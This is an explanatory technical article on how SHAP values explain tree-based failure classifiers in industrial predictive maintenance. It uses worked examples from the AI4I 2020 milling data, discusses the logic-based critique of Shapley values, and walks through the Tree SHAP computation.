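# SHAP Explanations of Tree-Based Anomaly Classifiers in Industrial Maintenance, and How Far They Can Be Trusted

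## Machine alarms, tree models and what an explanation is asked to do

Predictive maintenance uses measurements from a working machine to judge when it will need repair, so that a crew can act before it breaks down. The older alternatives are to repair a machine after it breaks down, or to replace parts on a fixed schedule whether or not they have worn out. In a typical predictive system, sensors record temperatures, speeds and loads, a statistical model turns the readings into a score, and a score above a set limit raises an alarm.

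Many of these models consist of decision trees, often hundreds of them, and nobody can work out the reasons for an alarm by reading that many trees. Engineers therefore run a second calculation that gives each input an attribution, a number that measures how much that input contributed to one output of the model. The usual choice is the SHAP value (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a total among players. Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, reviewed 102 papers and found SHAP far more often than any other method.

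### From sensor readings to a table

A tree model needs a table with one row per case and one column per input, but raw signals rarely arrive in that form. An accelerometer on a bearing, for example, may produce thousands of values a second. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) describes the common solution of condensing the signal into a few summary figures, such as its root mean square (roughly, how strong the vibration is) and its kurtosis (how spiky it is).

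Trucks condense some of their sensor data on board. Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) published records of one anonymous engine component across a fleet of Scania trucks in *SCANIA Component X dataset*. The readings are running counters and histograms; a histogram might hold the distance driven in each of several bands of outside temperature. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) kept only the last readout from each truck and added eight facts about its specification. This gave them one row per truck, with 23,550 rows for training. They acknowledge that this loses information, since a counter's final value doesn't show whether it climbed steadily or jumped last week.

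A model that learns to recognize failure also needs labels, and these can be less reliable than they look. The Scania labels come from workshop invoices and work orders, and any component that a workshop replaced or repaired counts as failed, so a healthy part replaced by mistake is recorded as a failure. For forecasting, engineers often label every record within a set period before a breakdown as faulty. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) mentions work on city buses that used a period of three months. Full breakdowns are scarce because companies usually repair equipment before it fails completely.

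### The AI4I 2020 milling data

Real records also make explanations hard to test, because often nobody knows for certain why a given machine failed. Matzka (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance Applications*, introduced AI4I 2020, a synthetic dataset that avoids this problem by generating failures from explicit rules.

The *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2020) holds 10,000 records of a milling process. Six columns serve as inputs: product quality (L, M or H, for low, medium or high), air temperature, process temperature, rotational speed, torque, and minutes of tool wear. Two more columns are identifiers. The other six are labels: one for each of five failure modes and an overall "machine failure" label, which equals 1 if any of the five applies. A model trained only on the overall label gets no information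 about which mode occurred.

| Failure mode | Rule | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wear | The tool reaches a randomly chosen wear time between 200 and 240 min, and a random draw then decides between failure and replacement | 51 failures (and 69 replacements) |
| Heat dissipation | Process temperature minus air temperature is below 8.6 K, and speed is below 1,380 rpm | 115 |
| Power | Torque times speed (in rad/s) is below 3,500 W or above 9,000 W | 95 |
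| Overstrain | Tool wear times torque exceeds 11,000 min·Nm for L products, 12,000 for M, 13,000 for H | 98 |
| Random | A 0.1% chance, whatever the readings | 5 |

(These are the repository's counts. Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, report 46 tool-wear failures and 19 random ones, and agree on the other three.)

Two pairs of inputs are correlated by construction. Air temperature follows a random walk around 300 K with a standard deviation of 2 K. Process temperature is the air temperature plus 10 K plus a second random walk with a standard deviation of 1 K, so most of its variation comes from the air temperature. Torque varies around 40 Nm with a standard deviation of 10 Nm. Speed is calculated from a power of 2,860 W, with noise added, and at a fixed power a higher torque means a lower speed. Zhao, Huang and colleagues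 (2025), in *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning*, measured a correlation of 0.88 between the two temperatures and −0.88 between speed and torque. The inverse link holds even though the 2,860 W figure is hard to reconcile with the records, where torque times speed in the first five rows is between 5.9 and 7.7 kW.

Now suppose a model raises an alarm on a low-quality product with these readings: air 302.5 K, process 310.8 K, speed 1,350 rpm, torque 50 Nm, tool wear 100 minutes. The temperature difference is 8.3 K, below the limit of 8.6 K, and the speed is below 1,380 rpm, so both halves of the heat-dissipation rule hold. The other rules do not apply:

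- Power: 1,350 rpm is 141.4 rad/s, and 141.4 × 50 gives about 7,070 W, well inside the permitted band.
- Overstrain: 100 × 50 is 5,000 min·Nm, less than half the limit for an L product.
- Tool wear: the tool is 100 minutes short of the earliest wear failure.

The fault is heat dissipation. The process temperature looks ordinary by itself, less than 1 K above its average of 310 K, but the process is barely warmer than the air around it, so heat leaves it more slowly. A random failure can occur in any record, so no reading can rule one out, but nothing here suggests one.

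### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. At each branch, the training algorithm finds the input and cut-off that best separate failures from healthy records, then repeats the search on each side of the cut. A new record passes through the tests until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, and its score is the share of training records in that leaf that failed. Dhande and colleagues give an example of a rule that a tree can learn from the milling data: if the temperature difference is below 8.6 K, and then the speed is below 1,380 rpm, predict failure. The alarm above would land in that leaf.

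That tree needs a column for the temperature difference, but AI4I has only the two temperatures. An ordinary tree tests one column at a time, so unless an engineer adds the difference as an input, the tree has to approximate it with separate cuts on each temperature. For example, it might test for an air temperature above 302.3 K and then a process temperature below 310.9 K, with other pairs of cuts for cooler and warmer days.

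Single trees are also unstable. A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. A random forest deals with this by averaging many trees that are deliberately made different. In the forest that Dhande and colleagues trained, each tree was built from its own random sample of the training records, drawn with repeats, which contained about 63% of the distinct records. Each split was chosen from only about three inputs, picked at random. The forest's score is the average of the trees' probabilities.

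Boosting builds its trees in sequence, each one correcting what the trees before it still get wrong, and in the gradient-boosted models common in maintenance it adds the results up. AMD's *Exploring XGBoost*, a guide to a widely used boosting library, gives the formula. For a record $x$ and a two-way choice between failure and no failure,

$$m(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m(x)}}$$

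where $b$ is a starting value, $f_k(x)$ is the number stored in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $k$, and $p(x)$ is the probability of failure. The raw sum $m(x)$ is in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Say the starting value is −3.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%, and the trees together add 3.9. The total is 0.5, and the probability is 62%. Equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability: one extra unit adds 5 percentage points at −3.4 and 23 points at 0. Anyone who reads attributions in log-odds has to keep that in mind.

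Tree models are no longer the most accurate choice for every tabular dataset. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) lists two pretrained neural networks, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2, as the state of the art among tabular foundation models, and keeps the boosted-tree library CatBoost as a strong baseline that needs no tuning. On the Scania truck dataset, though, the boosted trees of Dimidov and colleagues had a lower total penalty, as defined by the dataset, than an earlier neural network that used the full time series (37,733 against 39,123).

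### Where to set the alarm

A score becomes an alarm only when it passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. A threshold of 50% is usually too high, because a missed failure costs much more than a wasted inspection. Dhande and colleagues assumed costs of 25,000 USD for a missed failure, 5,000 for a repair planned in time and 500 for a false alarm. If the model's probability of failure $p$ is trustworthy, raising an alarm costs $5{,}000p + 500(1-p)$ on average, and not raising one costs $25{,}000p$. The alarm is cheaper when $p$ exceeds 500/20,500, or about 2.4%.

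In practice, they tried thresholds from 1% to 99% and kept the one with the lowest cost on the training data. Averaged over five random splits, the random forest caught 64 of the 66 failures among 2,000 test records and raised 207 false alarms, so about three in four of its alarms were false. It still had the lowest cost of the eight models they compared.

The Scania figures are even more lopsided. The dataset's penalties range from 7 to 10 for a false alarm and from 200 to 500 for failing to flag a degrading truck at all. The XGBoost model that Dimidov and colleagues selected flagged 128 of the 142 degrading trucks in the test set, but also 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy ones, so about one alarm in 26 was real. They concede that this many false alarms turns the policy back into a kind of preventive maintenance.

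### Learning without failure labels

Everything so far describes classifiers, which learn from records labelled "failed" or "healthy". A plant with no recorded failures cannot train a classifier, but it can train a detector, which learns the usual pattern of the data and scores records by how far they depart from it.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure detector for the compressed-air units on Metro do Porto trains. A neural network learns to reproduce the sensor readings of normal operation, and a large error marks a stretch of data as abnormal. The initial threshold is the third quartile of the errors plus three times the interquartile range, and only a run of abnormal stretches counts as a failure. Isolation forests also detect anomalies, using random trees to score a record as anomalous when it takes few splits to separate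 it from the rest.

Researchers use the terms for anomaly detection inconsistently. Gama and colleagues call their detector unsupervised, but it learns only from examples of normal behaviour, so Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026) would call it semi-supervised. Their paper, *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime*, also describes anomaly detection as typically sorting records into two classes, normal and anomalous, which is why a failure classifier can also be called an anomaly detector.

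A classifier's score measures how closely a record resembles past failures, while a detector's score measures how unusual the record is. Pashami and colleagues distinguish an anomaly (a significant departure from normal) from a fault (a departure beyond what the equipment is permitted), and an unusual job or unusual weather can cause an anomaly when nothing is broken. An explanation of a detector's alarm can therefore show why the record is unusual, but not whether the equipment has a fault.

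### What the reasons are for

Gama and colleagues retell a story well known in the field. A train came into the workshop after a correct alarm in its compressed-air unit, but the workshop replaced the wrong part, and within hours the train was back with the same problem. An engineer responding to an alarm has to choose what to inspect, and often has to find the cause as well, so that the repair lasts. When three in four alarms are false, or 25 in 26, the engineer also needs grounds for dismissing most of them.

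Pashami and colleagues give a longer list of needs: locating the fault, foreseeing its consequences, planning the repair, and learning why the fault arose. They argue that methods which rank inputs by importance, by far the most popular kind of explanation, meet none of these needs. That seems too harsh for the most modest use, since a ranking can at least suggest where to look first. But it can do so only if it relates to the machine, and on this point people tend to confuse three different questions.

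An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what drove the model's score, even if the model is wrong about the machine. The score comes from arithmetic inside the trees, so an analyst can check the explanation without inspecting the machine.

The data can associate an input with failure even when that input is not the cause. In the milling records, heat-dissipation failures happen only at low speed, which tends to come with high torque. High torque therefore tends to accompany these failures, although the rule for them does not mention torque. Torque is a proxy, an input that predicts a failure because it accompanies the cause. Pashami and colleagues give a factory example. If certain faults happened to occur only in winter during the year of data collection, a model may learn to rely on the outside temperature and then miss the same faults in summer.

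The milling data allow a direct test of whether an explanation identifies what physically failed, because the rule stands in for the physics. In the example, reducing the torque alone from 50 to 40 Nm does not prevent the failure. Raising the speed alone to 1,400 rpm does, and so does warming the process by half a degree, because this widens the temperature gap to 8.8 K. A model that relied on torque could still have raised this alarm, and a faithful explanation would then list torque. A mechanic who took the list for a diagnosis would inspect the wrong thing.

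Zhao and colleagues make a similar mistake on the same dataset. Their SHAP analysis ranks process temperature first, with higher values raising the predicted risk, and they take this as confirmation that excessive heat signals stressed components or poor cooling. But under the dataset's rules, a hotter process at a given air temperature moves the machine further from heat-dissipation failure, and no other type of failure depends on temperature. Their inputs also included the heat-dissipation label itself, which would not be known when a real alarm goes off. The SHAP values may still describe their model accurately.

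## How Shapley values divide one alarm score among the sensors

The heat-dissipation alarm on the milling machine needed both a small temperature difference and a low speed, so it isn't obvious how much of the score belongs to each. Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such problems in 1953. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the extra profit the company makes when that employee joins a group of colleagues, averaged over all the groups that might be there. For an alarm, the inputs replace the employees and the model's score replaces the profit.

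### The formula

The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Bigr)$$

- $D$ is the full set of $d$ inputs. $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in the group.
- $v(S)$ is the value function, the rule for what the model outputs when only the inputs in $S$ are known.
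- The difference in the large brackets is the step that the score takes when input $i$ joins the group.
- The fraction is the weight of that step in the average.

The weight is the probability that, when the readings are revealed one at a time in random order, the inputs revealed before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. This happens in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of the $d!$ possible orders. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the score when input $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders. The milling data have six inputs, so there are 720 orders. Input $i$ comes first in a sixth of them, so the empty group has a weight of 1/6. If exactly two inputs come before $i$, they can be any of ten pairs, each with a weight of 1/60, so the pairs also have a total weight of 1/6.

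Six inputs form 64 groups, so the calculation needs 64 values of $v$. Each extra input doubles that number, and 30 inputs would need more than a billion. Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid evaluating every group separately.

### Filling in the missing readings

A tree model needs a complete record, so $v(S)$ is undefined until someone chooses what to put in the columns for sensors outside $S$. The Shapley formula does not specify how to fill them. Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms for Shapley explanations and sort them by how they remove an input and how they estimate the result in a reasonable time.

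The simplest choice is to copy the missing readings from one fixed baseline record. Chen and colleagues show how much the Shapley values depend on that record, using a linear model with a column for gender and a baseline of zeros. A man's gender gets a Shapley value of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes male as 1. On the milling machine, a baseline of zeros would mean an air temperature of 0 K and a spindle that isn't turning. An average record makes more sense for temperatures, but the categories L, M and H have no average.

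Marginal SHAP uses many records. For a model $f$ and an alarm $x$, its value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ stands for the alarm's own readings in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the other readings, drawn from the background data. To find $v$ for speed alone in the milling alarm, an analyst takes each background record, overwrites its speed with 1,350 rpm, leaves everything else as it was, runs the model and averages the scores. For speed and torque together, the analyst overwrites both columns. With no inputs known, $v$ is the average score of the untouched background data.

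*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes this as the most common value function and uses the name "interventional" for it. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal", because the only intervention is on the numbers that go into the model, and nobody touches the machine. (The main alternative, conditional SHAP, fills the gaps with values that tend to occur together with the known ones. When the inputs are independent, the two versions agree.)

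The meaning of a SHAP value is easiest to see in a linear model, where an input's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the alarm's reading and the background average. Suppose each extra Nm of torque adds 0.05 to the log-odds, and the background torque averages 40 Nm. An alarm reading of 50 Nm then gets a value of 0.5. If the background average were 50 Nm instead, the same reading would get a value of zero, even though the model and the alarm were unchanged.

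### The heat-dissipation rule by hand

Let A be the condition that the temperature difference is below 8.6 K, and B the condition that the speed is below 1,380 rpm. To keep the arithmetic short, treat A and B as the only two inputs, and let the score be 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose A holds in 20% of the background records and B in 10%, independently of each other. (These rates are for illustration and do not come from the dataset.)

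With nothing known, the average score is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If A is known to hold, the score depends on B, which holds in a tenth of the records, so $v(\{A\}) = 0.1$. In the same way $v(\{B\}) = 0.2$, and with both known the score is 1. Two inputs have only two orders:

| Order of revealing | Step for A | Step for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| B, then A | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18 |
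| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The two values add up to 0.98, which is the alarm's score of 1 minus the background average of 0.02.

Both conditions are equally necessary, yet low speed gets more credit because it is rarer in the background, so learning of it moves the average further. For this kind of rule, the gap in credit equals the difference between the two background rates, here 0.2 − 0.1. The rule gives an engineer no reason to correct the speed first, even though it ranks higher, because undoing either condition takes the score from 1 to 0 rather than lowering it by that condition's Shapley value (0.54 for low speed, 0.44 for the other).

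A different background changes the split. If the background records all come from a slow cutting job, so that B holds in every one, low speed gets 0 and the temperature difference gets 0.8. Low speed is still necessary for the alarm, but it no longer distinguishes this record from the background records.

If the rule uses "or" instead of "and", either condition alone gives a score of 1. The overall failure label in the milling data works this way, and a machine can meet the rules for two failure modes at once. With the same rates, the background average is 0.28 and A and B each get 0.36. Undoing one condition leaves the score at 1, because the other still holds. So a value of 0.44 can belong to a condition whose removal clears the alarm, and a value of 0.36 to one whose removal has no effect. An engineer can't tell from the values alone which kind of rule produced them.

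### What the formula guarantees

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of requirements. In terms of an alarm, they come to the following.

**The values add up.** For marginal SHAP,

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d$$

In any one order of revealing the sensors, the changes in score add up to the alarm's score minus the background average. Each Shapley value is a sensor's average change across all orders, so the values add up to the same difference. If a boosted model gives an alarm log-odds of 0.5 and the background average is −4, the values add up to 4.5.

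**Marginal SHAP gives zero credit to an unused input.** If no tree tests the product's serial number, overwriting that column never changes a score, so the column gets no credit. Conditional SHAP can give credit to an unused input that is correlated with a used one, as Chen and colleagues point out.

**Interchangeable inputs get equal values.** Two inputs are interchangeable if adding either one to any group that contains neither changes the score by the same amount. A and B in the "and" rule aren't interchangeable because their background rates differ.

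**Consistency.** Suppose an engineer retrains the model, and an input's step is now at least as large as before for every group it can join. The input's Shapley value can't go down, because all the weights in the formula are positive. But if the step grows for some groups and shrinks for others, the value can go up or down.

**SHAP values can be added across the trees in a model.** A boosted model adds up its trees' outputs in log-odds, so an analyst can compute each tree's SHAP values separately and add them for each sensor. This works only in log-odds. If each value is then converted into a probability, the values no longer add up to the model's score.

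These guarantees hold for any value function the analyst chooses, but a different choice gives different Shapley values. The guarantees don't ensure that a reading's value equals the drop in score after a repair, or that the reading with the highest value determines the outcome, though a maintenance engineer might expect either.

### A criticism from logic

The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have repeatedly criticized Shapley values for that last gap, starting with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They object to the exact values, whereas most earlier complaints about SHAP concerned approximations and software. Their main examples are small decision trees that a reader can check by hand.

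Their standard of comparison is logical sufficiency. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at the alarm's readings guarantees the same output, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is minimal if leaving out any member breaks that guarantee. An input is *relevant* to this output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

A and B are relevant in both rules. In the "and" rule, the only minimal sufficient set is A and B together, while in the "or" rule, A and B are each a minimal sufficient set alone. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a tree with four yes-or-no inputs. For one of its records, the minimal sufficient sets are inputs {1, 4} and {3, 4}. Input 2 is in neither set, so it is irrelevant for this record. The tree does test it, but both branches of that test lead to the same output when inputs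 1 and 4 keep their values.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) found cases where an irrelevant input has a non-zero SHAP value, where it outranks a relevant input, and where a relevant input gets exactly zero. In the paper's example tree, only one of the four inputs is irrelevant, and it has the largest absolute SHAP value.

The clearest case needs only two inputs. It comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. Both inputs are 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the model's score is:

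| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Their own table prints −3 in the first row. Their formula gives −2, and only −2 fits the averages they list.)

Take the record (1, 1), with a score of 1. Once $x_1$ is 1, the score is 1 whatever $x_2$ may be, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The value function gives 0.5 with nothing known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.5 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both. Hence

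$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1.5)=0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5$$

The input that settles the score gets nothing, and the input that makes no difference to this record gets everything.

$x_1$ gets a value of zero because its two contributions cancel. It raises the average from 0.5 to 1 when it comes first and lowers it from 1.5 to 1 when it comes second. The credit for $x_2$ comes entirely from records with $x_1 = 0$, where $x_2$ matters. Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the problem to this influence of scores far from the record being explained, which can shift the averages by any amount. If the two upper scores were −59 and 21, $x_2$ would get a value of 10 at (1, 1), while $x_1$ would still get 0 and the score would still be 1.

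This doesn't contradict the guarantee about unused inputs, because the model does use $x_2$ for other records. Conditional SHAP wouldn't help, because the inputs are independent and both versions therefore give the same values. The exact zero is more fragile than the ranking. If $x_2$ were 1 in only 30% of the records, $x_1$ would get 0.2 instead of zero and $x_2$ would get 0.7, but the ranking would be the same.

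### From small trees to smooth models

Marques-Silva and colleagues designed these examples to make Shapley values fail, and they say openly that they choose the leaf values to force the zeros. Their later papers address the objection that the examples are contrived by trying to show that the effect needs neither tiny trees nor strange scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the demand for practical examples by arguing that exact values are infeasible to compute for most complex classifiers, so nobody can run the comparison on them.

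*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, April 2026), the most recent overview, goes beyond trees. One of its models resembles the table above but has two inputs that vary continuously between −0.5 and 1.5. When the first input is above 0.5, it alone determines the score. When it is below 0.5, the score averages −2 or 2, depending on the second input. At (1, 1), the first input again gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets 0.5. In another model, which has no jumps and a limit on how steeply it can rise, the deciding input also gets zero while the other does not, so the sharp cuts in decision trees are not the cause.

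None of this shows how often a maintenance team would encounter the problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) come closest to a count in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. They ran the SHAP software on every possible record of six small trees and found that an irrelevant input had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases. But the trees came from the earlier critical papers, so the figure is weak evidence about trees trained on sensor data.

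Cancellation mainly requires an input whose effect reverses, and in the milling rules the effect of speed reverses depending on torque. At a torque of 20 Nm, raising the speed from 1,350 to 1,800 rpm takes the power from about 2,800 to 3,800 W and ends a power failure. At 50 Nm, the same change takes it from about 7,100 to 9,400 W and causes one. A SHAP value for speed averages over both situations, so partial cancellation is quite possible in a realistic model, though an exact zero would be a coincidence.

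### The proposed repairs

The critics would keep Shapley's formula. In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues blame only the value function and propose replacements for it.

The mildest replacement still takes an average, but first converts each output to 1 if it matches the alarm's output (or is close enough, for a numerical score) and to 0 if it doesn't. The value function is then the share of records that give the alarm's output when the inputs in $S$ are fixed. In the example above, this removes the distorting scores of −2 and 2, so $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. A version of the SHAP software modified in this way had no mismatches on the six trees. The replacement is of limited use for alarms, though. If the model already outputs 1 for "failure" and 0 for "no failure", it doesn't change an alarm's Shapley values, and the paper acknowledges that yes-or-no functions can still produce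 the original problem.

A stricter replacement drops averages altogether: $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ is a sufficient set and 0 if it isn't. An input then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Applied to the three examples so far, the value functions give:

| Example | Marginal SHAP | Share with the same output | Sufficient or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.44, 0.54 | 0.44, 0.54 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A or B | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.5, 0.5 |
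| $x_1$, $x_2$ at (1, 1) | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |

The last column looks right for the critics' example, and it removes the odd extra weight given to the rarer condition in the "and" rule, but it still doesn't distinguish "and" from "or". The values always add up to 1, so they no longer account for the size of the score. None of them is ever negative, so no reading can count as evidence against an alarm. Sufficiency must hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no machine would produce, such as a process 50 K colder than the air around it. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of logical circuit on which ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute, computing the new values is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

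Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this problem with a tool called nuSHAP, which checks sufficiency only against a sample of records. It declares a set of inputs sufficient if no record in the sample matches the alarm on those inputs but has a different output. They concede that such explanations are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. nuSHAP is meant to be more rigorous than SHAP, but it can wrongly declare a set sufficient if the sample lacks a record that would disprove it.

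They also compared the two tools' rankings on eleven datasets, scoring the overlap among the top five inputs from 0 to 1. Average overlap was about 0.7 and 0.84 on the two datasets with single decision trees, between 0.05 and 0.43 on the three with boosted trees, and zero on images of handwritten digits. These results are more mixed than the 2026 overview suggests when it repeats them and concludes that there is "essentially no correlation". Low overlap is also expected from two tools that measure different things, and it doesn't show which is more useful. The comparison leaves a further gap for tree models because the SHAP runs used general-purpose methods, not Tree SHAP.

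Another repair addresses a weakness that the critics found in their own work. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) object that classifying groups of inputs only as sufficient or not is too coarse, because two groups may both fall short of sufficiency although one rules out far more of the records that would change the output. They therefore count those records. In their example with three inputs, no single change can alter the output. Changing inputs 1 and 2 together can alter it in one way, inputs 1 and 3 in four ways, and inputs 2 and 3 in two ways. The all-or-nothing version gives each input a third of the total, while the refined version gives inputs 1, 2 and 3 about 36%, 21% and 43%. The refined version takes polynomial time for a single decision tree, which makes it practical there, but a forest or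 a boosted model is harder.

### Average contribution or logical sufficiency

Nobody disputes the critics' arithmetic, only whether it shows a fault. Létoffé and colleagues think it does, and in 2026 they called for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. They quote one defence of SHAP, based on its record in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of the paper that introduced it. They rightly give this defence no weight.

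A better defence is that SHAP and logical sufficiency measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between the background average and the score according to each input's average contribution. In the two-input example that difference is 0.5. For anyone who doesn't yet know $x_1$, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1.5, and the Shapley value includes that step by design. Logical sufficiency concerns what would keep the output unchanged, and a rule for dividing a difference from the average doesn't have to agree with it. The critics define a misleading value as one that disagrees with their notion of relevance.

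That definition also includes cases that are unlikely to mislead anyone. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either the heat-dissipation rule or the overstrain rule holds, with independent background rates of 2% and 1%. In a given alarm, only the heat rule holds. That is enough to trigger the alarm, so the absence of overstrain is irrelevant, but it still gets a SHAP value of about −0.005. The negative value means only that a machine without overstrain is slightly less likely than average to trigger an alarm.

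Marques-Silva and colleagues note, however, that earlier work on Shapley explanations, published in 2010, interpreted a value of zero as "no contribution". That interpretation is wrong in the two-input example, because changing $x_1$ is the only way to change the score. Anyone who defends SHAP as a measure of average contribution must therefore accept that a low value does not make a reading safe to ignore. An engineer facing an alarm often wants to know what would clear it, which is closer to the critics' question than to Shapley's. For one or two suspect readings, the engineer can test this directly by changing the reading in the record, running the model again and checking whether the score falls below the alarm threshold.

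## How Tree SHAP computes the values and which settings change them

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced Tree SHAP, a pair of algorithms that compute SHAP values by working through the branches of each tree. Path-dependent Tree SHAP fills in missing readings using the tree's stored counts of how many training records went down each branch. The other algorithm computes marginal SHAP. The two can give different SHAP values for the same alarm, and by default the software chooses between them based on whether the user supplies background data.

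### Why trees make the sum manageable

Computing Shapley values directly from the formula requires a pass through every tree for each of the $2^d$ possible groups of the $d$ inputs. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that explaining one alarm this way takes roughly $T L d \times 2^d$ steps, for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each. For a model of 100 trees with 64 leaves each, that is about 2.5 million steps with the six milling inputs, which a computer handles easily, but about 200 trillion with 30 inputs.

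Tree SHAP can break this sum into small parts because SHAP values add up across trees and, within each tree, across leaves. A leaf's contribution depends only on the inputs that the tree tests on the path to it. In a tree six levels deep, each path tests at most six inputs, so each leaf involves at most 64 groups, even if the machine has 30 sensors. The two variants use different shortcuts to avoid listing even those groups.

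### The path-dependent variant

To find $v(S)$, the path-dependent variant works down the tree from the root. At each split, if the tested input is in $S$, the calculation follows the branch that the alarm takes. If it isn't, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. The result is the weighted average of the leaf values it reaches.

This example uses the heat-dissipation rule again, where A is a temperature difference below 8.6 K and B is a speed below 1,380 rpm, but now the two conditions are correlated. A holds in 20% of the records, B in 10%, and both in 8%. If A and B were independent, both would hold in only 2%. The tree tests A at the root, and tests B only where A holds. The leaf where both hold has the value 1, and the other leaves have the value 0. B holds in 40% of the records where A holds (8 in 20).

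With nothing known, the weights along the path to the failure leaf are 0.2 and 0.4, so $v = 0.08$. Knowing A raises the first weight to 1, which multiplies $v$ by 5, so $v(\{A\}) = 0.4$. Knowing B instead raises the second weight to 1, which multiplies $v$ by 2.5, so $v(\{B\}) = 0.2$. With both known, $v = 1$.

Every leaf works this way. If a leaf has the value $c$, and $w$ is the product of the training shares along its path, its part of the value function is

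$$v(S) = c\,w \prod_{i \in S} q_i$$

where the product runs over the known inputs on the path. The multiplier $q_i$ is 1 divided by the training shares at the tests of input $i$, or 0 if the alarm fails any of those tests.

The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of a group, so the algorithm needs just one total for each size. For three inputs, the totals for sizes 0 to 3 are $1$, $q_1+q_2+q_3$, $q_1q_2+q_1q_3+q_2q_3$, and $q_1q_2q_3$. When the path reaches a new input, each total grows by the new multiplier times the previous total for the next smaller size. For a path with ten different inputs, the algorithm keeps 11 running totals instead of handling 1,024 groups separately.

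At the leaf, the algorithm removes one input at a time from the totals to find its value. If the path has $m$ different inputs, and $e_s$ is the total for groups of size $s$ with input $i$ left out, the leaf contributes

$$\phi_i = c\,w\,(q_i-1)\sum_{s=0}^{m-1}\frac{s!\,(m-s-1)!}{m!}\,e_s$$

For A, that gives $0.08 \times 4 \times (\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 2.5) = 0.56$. For B, it gives $0.08 \times 1.5 \times (\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 5) = 0.36$. The two add up to 0.92, which is the alarm's score (1) minus the average score (0.08).

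Removing an input from a path takes a number of steps proportional to the tree's depth $h$, and each path has at most $h$ inputs to remove. Explaining one alarm from a model with $T$ trees of $L$ leaves each therefore takes about $TLh^2$ steps. For 100 trees of depth six with 64 leaves each, that is about 230,000 steps, whether the machine has six sensors or 30.

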